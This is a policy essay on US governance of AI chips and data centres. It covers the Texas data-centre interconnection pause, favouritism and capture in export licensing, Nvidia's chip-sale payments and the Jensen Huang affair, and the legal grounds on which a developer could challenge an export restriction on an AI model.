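He had grounds for concern, because large power users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. Many of these projects will never be built, and officials needed to find out which ones were real. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the commission had already asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use but received only 28 replies.

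It is unclear which law allowed Abbott to order a general pause. Texas had already passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, which requires large power users to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency and disclose duplicate requests (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The state could presumably reject a project that failed these conditions, but they don't obviously let a governor stop projects that meet them. This uncertainty made no practical difference in August, because ERCOT complied with the order the same day.

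Texas Governor Abbott's directive to pause data centre connections covered projects of any size in ERCOT's queue, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), but ERCOT stopped final approvals only for those of 75 megawatts or more. Projects outside ERCOT's region, or with their own power and no grid connection, could go ahead. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centres that might face delays at about 300. ERCOT had already planned some audits, according to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), so Abbott was partly speeding up and expanding an existing process.

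On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished its review. He lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. On 13 November, the governor's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, although the review was not finished. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* quotes Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complaining that the agency had restarted without sharing the results or explaining how it would use them.

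Kern, citing Politico, reports that the first permit after the restart apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. This alone is not evidence of favouritism. But Abbott had tied the end of the pause to the completion of a review, and his own office then decided that partial completion was enough. A fixed end date would have left less room for suspicion.

The grid pause still appears to be in force. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, and a project that cannot connect to the grid has limited use for a building permit. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, so Texas seems to have got the information by making grid access depend on an answer, after asking for it had failed. The public will see much less of this information. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water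 usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six had said they were open to it.

ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December, and the commission will discuss it on 17 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws on data centres, so developers that satisfy Abbott's audit may still have to wait.

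## Who benefits from exemptions and special terms?

When an official can approve one company's application and refuse another's, companies will compete for approval. The winner may have the safest product or just the best access to the official. Outsiders often can't tell which, especially in export control, where licence files are confidential.

### Capture, favouritism and expert advice

Regulatory capture occurs when officials use public power to serve a private interest that has influence over them. In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and that it mainly benefits them. A subsidy attracts new rivals who claim a share of it, so he expected established companies to prefer rules that keep rivals out. Some of his evidence came from limits on truck weights in the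 1930s, which tended to be looser in states where trucks threatened the railways less.

Favouritism means treating one company better than a similar one for reasons the law does not recognise. It can happen without lobbying, as when an official helps a friend's company that never asked. Retaliation means treating a company worse because it criticised or opposed the government. Relying on a company's expertise is different from all of these and often sensible, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer, and an official who refused to talk to them would make worse decisions.

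If BIS approves one company's chip sale and refuses a rival's nearly identical application, the result could be honest or corrupt. If the file shows that the rival's buyer had resold chips before, the refusal was probably honest. If the successful company helped write a test that only its own product could pass, that suggests capture. Favouritism is more likely if the staff recommended refusal and a senior official overruled them without explanation after a call from the company's chief executive. An investigator therefore needs the staff's recommendations, a record of who contacted whom, and the outcomes of similar applications.

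In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused the move. Few accusations about AI policy come close to meeting this demanding standard.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The interviewees mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. They gave their impressions of a period before Washington had restricted any model, so the study is more useful for identifying channels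 of influence to watch than for measuring how much capture occurs.

### Political donations and tariff exemptions

Tariffs provide better evidence because companies' requests for relief from them are public. After the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exclude a product. The office published the factors it would consider, including whether the product was available outside China and whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm.

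In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, the finance scholars Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas examined roughly 7,000 tariff exemption requests from publicly traded companies. After accounting for other differences between applicants, they found that donations to Republicans predicted a higher chance of approval and donations to Democrats a lower one. The chance was roughly one in five for companies that supported Republicans and one in ten for those that supported Democrats.

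The donations were not random, so the study cannot rule out every other explanation. Companies that donate may also hire better lawyers, for example. But good lawyers should help a company whichever party it supports, so they would not explain why donations to Democrats hurt. The study also does not show that any official looked up a donation before deciding.

A tariff exclusion covered a product, so competitors that imported the same product also benefited, whereas a chip licence helps only the company that holds it. A company should therefore gain more from favouritism in licensing. But security staff at several agencies review chip licences, and they may resist political pressure better than trade officials do.

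The Trade Representative's office had published criteria and a written application process, which is more than a company gets before an "is informed" letter. Politics still seems to have affected its decisions, perhaps partly because its internal reasoning was hard to check. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Trade Representative's office had not fully documented its procedures for deciding requests. Nobody outside government can run a similar study of chip licences while BIS keeps the applications secret.

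### Paying for permission to sell chips

The Trump administration has openly asked for money in exchange for some chip licences. In August 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China if the company paid the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to similar terms. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something" in return.

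No published rule required the payment. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had not issued a regulation (Fortune, 2025). According to *Nvidia warns Trump's chip fee on China could trigger lawsuits, hit sales* (Mukherjee, 2025), the company had not shipped any H20s under the new licences at that point. Nvidia warned that such a request could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

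Trump announced a 25% charge for the more powerful H200 in December 2025, and this time his administration gave the charge a legal form, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary decides will strengthen the US supply chain. The next day, BIS published a rule that lets exporters apply to sell H200s to China if a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

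The chips are made in Taiwan but have to enter the United States for testing, and the tariff applies when they arrive. If Nvidia imports $100 million worth of H200s on their way to China, it owes $25 million. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the arrangement as a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. The Congressional Research Service also cites reporting that the laboratory test is widely thought to exist so that the government can collect its 25%.

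### The ban on licence fees

Under the export-control statute, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The H20 arrangement looks like a clear breach, because Trump offered the licences in exchange for the money. House members raised this objection in a September 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). The Office of Rep. Amo later wrote to Commerce to ask how it could collect the 25% despite the ban.

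The government has a better defence of the H200 charge because the charge is a tariff under a different law, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The tariff is not identical to a charge for a licence, since it could apply to some chips that stay in the country and would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China.

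Dong, who works for an advocacy group, replies that the government has only changed where it collects the fee. The exemptions support her, because Trump justified the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign chips but exempted nearly all the imported chips that Americans would use. The words "in connection with" are also broad enough to cover a charge under another statute. But courts appear not to have ruled on what those words mean, and they have traditionally given presidents some latitude over section 232 tariffs.

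### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on the goods themselves and to charges on things closely tied to exporting, such as insurance for goods at sea. The clause allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, and fees that fairly match the cost of a government service. A charge set as a percentage of the chips' value is unlikely to qualify as such a fee, because inspecting an expensive chip need not cost more than inspecting a cheap one.

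The Tax Policy Center considers the 15% payment on Nvidia's H20s an export tax in effect. But the H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, and some court decisions suggest that the Constitution's Export Clause protects only goods leaving American soil. The H200s do pass through the United States, which strengthens the constitutional objection even though the government calls its charge on them an import duty. The administration may have reduced its problem with the fee ban while giving itself a bigger problem with the Export Clause.

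| | H20 payment | H200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 15% of revenue from sales to China | 25% of the value of the imported chips |
| Legal form | No published regulation when announced | Import tariff, plus a separate BIS licensing rule |
| Ban on licence fees | Probably violated | Disputed, because the money comes through a tariff |
| Ban on export taxes | Uncertain, because the chips may never enter the United States | Serious objection, because the chips enter only to leave again |

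Even a lawful charge on exports would give the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security staff might oppose. The Cato Institute warns that a president who can set export taxes on his own has obvious opportunities for favouritism. He could charge one company 10% and its rival 30%, or waive the charge for a supporter.

### Who could sue over the payments?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Nvidia clearly has an injury, because it pays the government 25% of its sales under the licences. But it also has a good reason not to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences, and Nvidia would then lose those sales entirely.

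Dong proposes many other plaintiffs. Cloud companies could say that they lost Chinese customers to the newly available chips, and American buyers could complain of higher prices or longer waits. But they object to the sales more than to the payments. If a judge struck down the charge and left the licences in place, Nvidia would sell to China more cheaply and these plaintiffs might be worse off. They would have to prove that the government would not have granted the licences without the payments. Trump's remarks help them, but officials could answer that they had also judged the sales safe.

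States may have a neater case, because the payment itself can reduce their tax revenue. Suppose a $100 million charge lowers Nvidia's taxable profit by the full amount, and California taxes a tenth of that profit at its corporate rate of 8.84%. California loses:

$100 million × 0.10 × 0.0884 = $884,000

Striking down the charge would restore that money without affecting the licences. The state would first have to show that Nvidia had not passed the cost on to buyers.

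In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement, seeking only access to its records. It was the only suit about the payments that the Congressional Research Service described in March. That month, an investor in another chipmaker, Intel, sued Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's chief executive over the sale of a 10% stake to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). A class action against Nvidia in November raised a different issue, accusing the company of misleading investors about possible chip diversion and its chief executive's ties to a customer, according to News' *Nvidia faces shareholder lawsuit over CEOs ties to suspected Chinese operative* (2026).

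### Exemptions by application

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, identify the risks of its product and explain how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the regulation would then decide. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years.

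An application would count as approved if the agency did not decide within 90 days. A company could appeal a refusal to the White House science office, which could override it.

Approval by default prevents officials from defeating an application by ignoring it, which can matter to a small company that may run out of money while it waits. But it also benefits applicants whose requests are too complicated to review in 90 days. Suppose a company wants a waiver for software that reads X-rays, and the agency's two specialists are busy with other cases. The waiver could take effect without anyone having judged the software safe or written down a reason for granting it.

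The override poses the greater risk to equal treatment. It would give the final decision to a White House office that depends more directly on the president than most regulators do. The Trade Representative's office, which ran the tariff exclusions, is also part of the Executive Office of the President. A waiver would cover only the applicant, and its competitors would stay under the old rule until they obtained their own waivers, so two companies with similar products could face different rules for years. Requiring the science office to publish its reasons and offer the same terms to similar applicants would reduce this risk without slowing approvals much.

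### What is known about the Nvidia affair

Nvidia's relationship with the White House came under scrutiny in November 2026, when the company's board began investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, was recruited to gather information for the Chinese government. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation. The two Huangs are not related.

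According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Jensen Huang has since testified that he had a sexual relationship with her from late 2024 to early 2026, and that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. The spying allegation remains unproven. China denies it, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

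Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them there. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas. One person familiar with the matter said that investigators did not view Nvidia as a target.

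The administration's role in Huang's return is better established. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November, and six days later its chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. They voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board to urge his return. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do," according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*.

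Trump said the directors had asked whether Huang's return would create a national security problem and that his administration had told them it would not. The board confirmed that it had received advice from senior officials. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments were still investigating Megaspeed, and that both had promised the week before to pursue any crimes it had committed. The president vouched for Huang while his own officials were investigating one of Nvidia's main customers. An investigator who later found evidence against Huang would have to contradict the president.

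In his House testimony, Huang also discussed disappearing messages he exchanged with Trump and a $25 million donation from Nvidia to the White House ballroom project. Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the affair "a huge corruption scandal". But there is no public evidence that the donation bought a licence or Huang's reinstatement, and Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him. Trump has said he acted to keep a valuable technology leader, which is also plausible.

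The timing of export decisions doesn't establish whether a company received favourable treatment. NPR's *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* (2025) had reported that officials paused planned limits on the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head. On the day that report appeared, officials told Nvidia that they would impose the limits after all. The pause could suggest favouritism, but the reversal doesn't show that the dinner had no effect. The government could have reversed itself because of the publicity or because its internal review had finished.

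BIS then tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes this as the first policy response to the scandal. A fully captured agency would be unlikely to impose such rules on the industry's largest company, though a partly captured one might once the public was watching. The internal records that could show why officials changed course on the H20 and H200 would be far more informative than the rule change. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate committee behind closed doors on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

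### Would licensing help the largest developers?

Opponents of licensing for frontier models make an argument that follows closely from Stigler's. If each safety review costs a developer $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion can easily afford it, but one with revenue of $10 million would have to spend half of that on a single review. The large company also has lawyers who know the regulator, and engineers whose methods the regulator may adopt as the standard for everyone. It may support licensing out of a sincere wish for safer models and still benefit because the rules hold back its competitors.

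A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers from these costs, but a challenger would start to face them just as its models became good enough to compete with the leaders. License conditions can also matter more than fees. For example, if every licensed developer had to monitor its users, a company that publishes its model weights could not comply, however careful it was.

Rasser, who proposes a statutory agency to review frontier models, replies that such an agency would be less exposed to capture than a system in which results depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". A report from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic, reached a cabinet secretary and helped set off the June order.

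The June order is good evidence that capture was possible, but weaker evidence that it occurred. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, so the order could have cost Amazon money, and its researchers may have reported the flaw because they thought it was dangerous. Still, officials could have sent Amazon's claim to an independent tester before acting on it, but export law did not require them to.

Rasser goes too far when he says that an agency's risk of capture is "strictly less". The tariff exclusions had an application process and published criteria, yet political donations still predicted which applicants won them. A permanent agency could also preserve an advantage for large developers that would otherwise end with a change of administration. Rasser proposes protections, including published findings, conflict-of-interest rules and funding from Congress instead of industry, but his argument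 depends heavily on whether legislators would adopt them.

The two sides are worried about partly different kinds of influence. Licensing gives large developers a reason to influence the rules, while open discretion gives every well-connected company a reason to influence individual decisions. Influence over a published rule is easier to detect because smaller developers can read the rule, calculate what it will cost them and object, whereas they may never hear about a private call to an official.

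## On what legal grounds can a restriction be challenged?

A developer that thinks an official restricted its model on weak evidence, or as a favour to a rival, would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A judge can set aside an agency's decision if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that officials ignored something important or gave reasons that don't fit their evidence. Congress has barred such suits for most export-control decisions. Challengers to those decisions have to argue instead that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, and both arguments are harder to win.

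### What the export statute takes away

The exemption is a single sentence in 50 U.S.C. § 4821. Under it, the APA's rules on public comment and formal hearings do not apply, nor does its entire chapter on court review. Agencies are also exempt from the APA's requirement that they usually warn a licence holder before withdrawing a licence. The only two exceptions concern penalties.

The biggest loss is judicial review of the agency's reasoning. In an ordinary APA case over the June 2026 order, Commerce would have had to give the judge the record it relied on. The judge could have asked whether officials tested the reported bypass and compared Fable 5 with rival models. If the record contained no answer, she could have set the order aside without deciding how dangerous Fable 5 was.

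The export-control act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) covers only actions taken under that act. If an agency restricts a developer under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the developer can still sue under the APA. It cannot use the APA to challenge an order by the President himself, because the Supreme Court doesn't count him as an agency. A developer can also bring constitutional claims against restrictions under the export-control act. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Court held that judges should not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress clearly said so, and the exemption mentions only the APA.

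### Action beyond legal authority

The leading case on the remaining claims is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020, Commerce put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its Entity List, which bars foreign parties from receiving most US exports, because it concluded that the mill used forced labour. The mill's owners denied this and also argued that Congress had told Commerce to list threats such as terrorists and weapons traffickers, in a provision that did not mention human-rights abusers.

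Without the APA, the owners had to show that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Such a claim succeeds only if the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. The judges repeated an earlier description of the claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

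The owners lost. Another provision lets Commerce take "any other action" needed to carry out the act unless the law prohibits it, and no law prohibited listing human-rights abusers. The judges also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

Some of the best criticisms of the June order are weak under this test. Commerce applied a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to the entire world, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own regulations. Commerce also skipped the interagency review described in section 4817, but it could reply that Congress never expressly forbade an interim control without that review.

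The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill that would extend export controls to cloud access, would not help a challenger much either. The mill's owners also cited a pending bill that would have added the power they said was missing. The judges answered that Congress might pass such a bill simply to settle the dispute, and that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

A challenger has a stronger case when it can point to an express prohibition. The 15% payment on Nvidia's H20 sales is unusually open to challenge because there is an express ban on licence fees. There is also a ban on controlling informational materials, which Legion invoked against the June order. The government's best answer is that it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as informational material, so Commerce did not make an obvious error by treating it as something else.

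### The end of *Chevron* deference

For forty years, courts applied *Chevron* deference, under which a judge accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if she would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, depending on how carefully the agency reasoned and whether its view has been consistent.

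In a dispute over hosted models, inconsistency would count against BIS, because for years it treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that the *Loper Bright* ruling is a particular concern for agencies like BIS that rely on broad terms such as "national security". BIS uses that term, whose meaning has kept expanding, to justify adding foreign companies to the Entity List.

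However, the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's chapter on court review, and the export act exempts actions taken under it from that chapter. The D.C. Circuit said in the Xinjiang case that *ultra vires* review was even more favourable to the agency than *Chevron*. The government can argue that the end of *Chevron* did not change this more lenient test. A developer could answer that interpreting the law was the courts' job long before Congress passed the APA, but no appeals court seems to have accepted that argument in an export case. *Loper Bright* is much more useful against an agency's order under IEEPA.

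### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for the most consequential powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to make power companies shift from coal towards cleaner sources. The agency had relied on its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court thought those words too vague to give it the power to restructure the energy market.

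In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that a government approval system for AI models would raise a major question, and they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They examine the Defense Production Act closely and find that it is meant to secure supplies, which makes it a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. They say very little about export control, which Commerce used nine months later.

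On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the President himself in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) and struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The law lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's conclusion that the words Trump relied on "cannot bear such weight". Roberts also noted that no earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs.

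A developer could make a similar argument about the June order, because Commerce relied on general words in an old kind of law to do something it had never done to an AI model. The justices also decided for themselves what IEEPA meant, without first asking whether Trump's error was extreme. That gives challengers some support for seeking fuller review outside the APA, although the Court did not consider the export act's exemption.

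The Supreme Court's tariff ruling bears more directly on the charges for selling chips to China than on the June order against Anthropic. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court separated the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The June order restricted exports, which is what Congress created the export-control system to do. A dispute over the order would depend on whether a chatbot's reply counts as an export.

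The six justices in the majority also disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two colleagues, thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because presidents have long had wide latitude there and Congress writes foreign-affairs statutes with that in mind. Two other justices joined him, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Roberts rejected such an exception for tariffs, but he stressed that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress. Congress also has the power to regulate foreign commerce, so a developer could argue that his reasoning extends to exports, though no majority has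 extended it that far.

A challenger could make the more ambitious claim of nondelegation, which is that Congress gave away its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who received it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. The export act's long list of aims probably provides enough guidance, even if that guidance is loose. Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate dissent in the tariff case, arguing that the limit does not apply to most powers over foreign trade.

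### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". To rely on it, a developer has to show that its model, or what people do with it, is speech. The closest precedent is also about export control. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and learned that he needed an export licence to publish it, because the government classed encryption software as a munition. A district court agreed that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to each other.

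In 1999, an appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein. It objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review. Much the same objections would apply to the June order. But the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the full court never issued a decision. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, but have allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

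Mark and Scher apply this to the parts of an AI system. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They expect courts to deny that protection to model weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to communicate with another person. They compare weights to compiled object code, and treat the Bernstein panel as having denied protection to object code. The panel left that question open, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

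The case for protecting a model's outputs is better. A person who uses a model to draft a pamphlet is speaking with a tool, and the Supreme Court has also protected people's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question "whether words strung together are speech". But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, declined to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

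Even if a model's outputs are speech, the government can argue that it restricted Fable because of what the model could do to a computer network. Courts apply "intermediate scrutiny" to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message, and such rules often survive. If a rule targets the content itself, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare notes that laws rarely pass this test. Either test could apply to an order against a model's hacking ability, since the dangerous output is both text and a working weapon.

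A government order to change a model would raise a separate objection. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that building a new model to the Pentagon's wishes would be compelled expression. Free speech offers almost no help against the November 2026 rule on remote access, because chips are much further from speech than models are. A company can discuss a chip's design publicly, but selling the chip communicates very little.

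### Prior restraint and licensing

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before publication, and courts presume it to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, however, a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

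Courts are more tolerant of a licensing scheme that limits the official's power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because a censor could delay a film for months while the exhibitor fought in court. It required the censor to decide quickly and, if he wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. The court hearing the case also had to rule promptly.

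Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval system for AI models in this way. They list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden of proof on the government. If these apply, the June order lacks nearly all of them. Commerce set no criteria or deadline for deciding whether to grant Anthropic a licence, and it left Anthropic or its customers to bring any court case. Congress had also removed the usual form of court review.

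The government's best reply is that an AI licence concerns safety, not the views expressed in a model's output. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a city could require permits for large events in a park without the full *Freedman* safeguards, because the city did not consider what anyone planned to say. Mark and Scher conclude that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards, which slightly overstates the ruling. The Court still required standards that guide the official's decision and allow effective review, and the June order had no standards that did either.

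### How wide is the path for regulation?

Mark and Scher think Congress could require developers to get approval before releasing a model, provided it writes the law carefully. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

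If a developer is about to post its weights on a public website, existing law seems to give the government as little power to stop it as Thorlin concludes. The export rules exclude published software, so BIS would have to explain why the weights don't qualify or stop the developer before it publishes them. Stopping publication could be challenged as a prior restraint, and relying on a general statute could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher largely agree about existing law, since they think no agency can currently restrict such a release.

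Mark and Scher disagree with Thorlin more over what a new statute could achieve. If weights are only instructions to a machine, Congress has a lot of room to regulate them and may not even need to include the *Freedman* safeguards. If posting weights is closer to publishing a technical manual, the government may need evidence of imminent harm, which it rarely has before a release. The Supreme Court has not settled this question. Lower courts have usually upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including restrictions on files for making guns at home, which supports Mark and Scher's position. But those files had a known function, whereas people use a general model for thousands of harmless purposes.

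The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also suggests that a statute would fare better in court than a letter. The justices unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or have it barred from US platforms. They assumed that the First Amendment applied and still found the law justified by the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The Nation (2025) called the decision "very good news" for AI regulation. Mondaq's *Supreme Court 2025* groups it with a ruling on age checks for pornography, in which the Court also applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

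A developer could try to distinguish its case from TikTok's. Congress had debated the danger of TikTok and named the app in a statute, and the company had a foreign parent that China could control. The June order came from one official and affected an American developer. These differences would matter less if Congress passed a law that defined the danger and set the licensing criteria.

### Due process for a suspended model

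The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's property without "due process of law", and companies count as persons for this purpose. A developer challenging a restriction on this ground must first show that it has a legitimate claim to something, since merely hoping to get it does not make it property. The Supreme Court made this point in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), when it ruled that a lecturer had no right to a hearing after his one-year contract expired. A developer that has launched a lawful product and signed up customers has a better claim than one still waiting for permission.

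The government would reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, a principle the Supreme Court has accepted since 1904. This reply is strong against a claim based only on lost foreign sales, but weaker if the order also stops the developer from serving Americans, as the June order did in practice.

If the developer has a property interest, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much procedure it is owed. A court weighs the importance of what the developer loses; the risk that officials have made a mistake, and how much that risk would fall with more procedure; and the government's interest, including the burden of the added procedure. In *Mathews*, the Court held that the government could stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing, because he could already respond in writing and because doctors' reports made mistakes less likely.

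Suppose that a model earns $5 million a day and officials suspend it over a claimed security flaw. They will lift the order after 18 days whatever happens, unless a hearing on day 3 shows that the claim is false. If it is false, the hearing saves the developer 15 days of revenue. If the chance of a mistake is one in five, the expected saving is:

15 × $5 million × 0.2 = $15 million

This calculation shows how valuable an early hearing can be compared with a few days of officials' time, although judges don't decide cases this way.

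The second factor also favours the developer, because its engineers know the model better than anyone in government and can often tell within hours whether a claimed bypass works. The third factor favours letting the government suspend the model before a hearing, since attackers could use the flaw while a hearing was pending. The Supreme Court has long let officials act first in such cases. In 1908 it allowed Chicago to seize rotten food from a cold store without a prior hearing. Officials can therefore probably suspend the model at once, provided they give the developer a hearing within days.

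*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows what such a hearing must include. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a naval training site. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still bring a due process claim and should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

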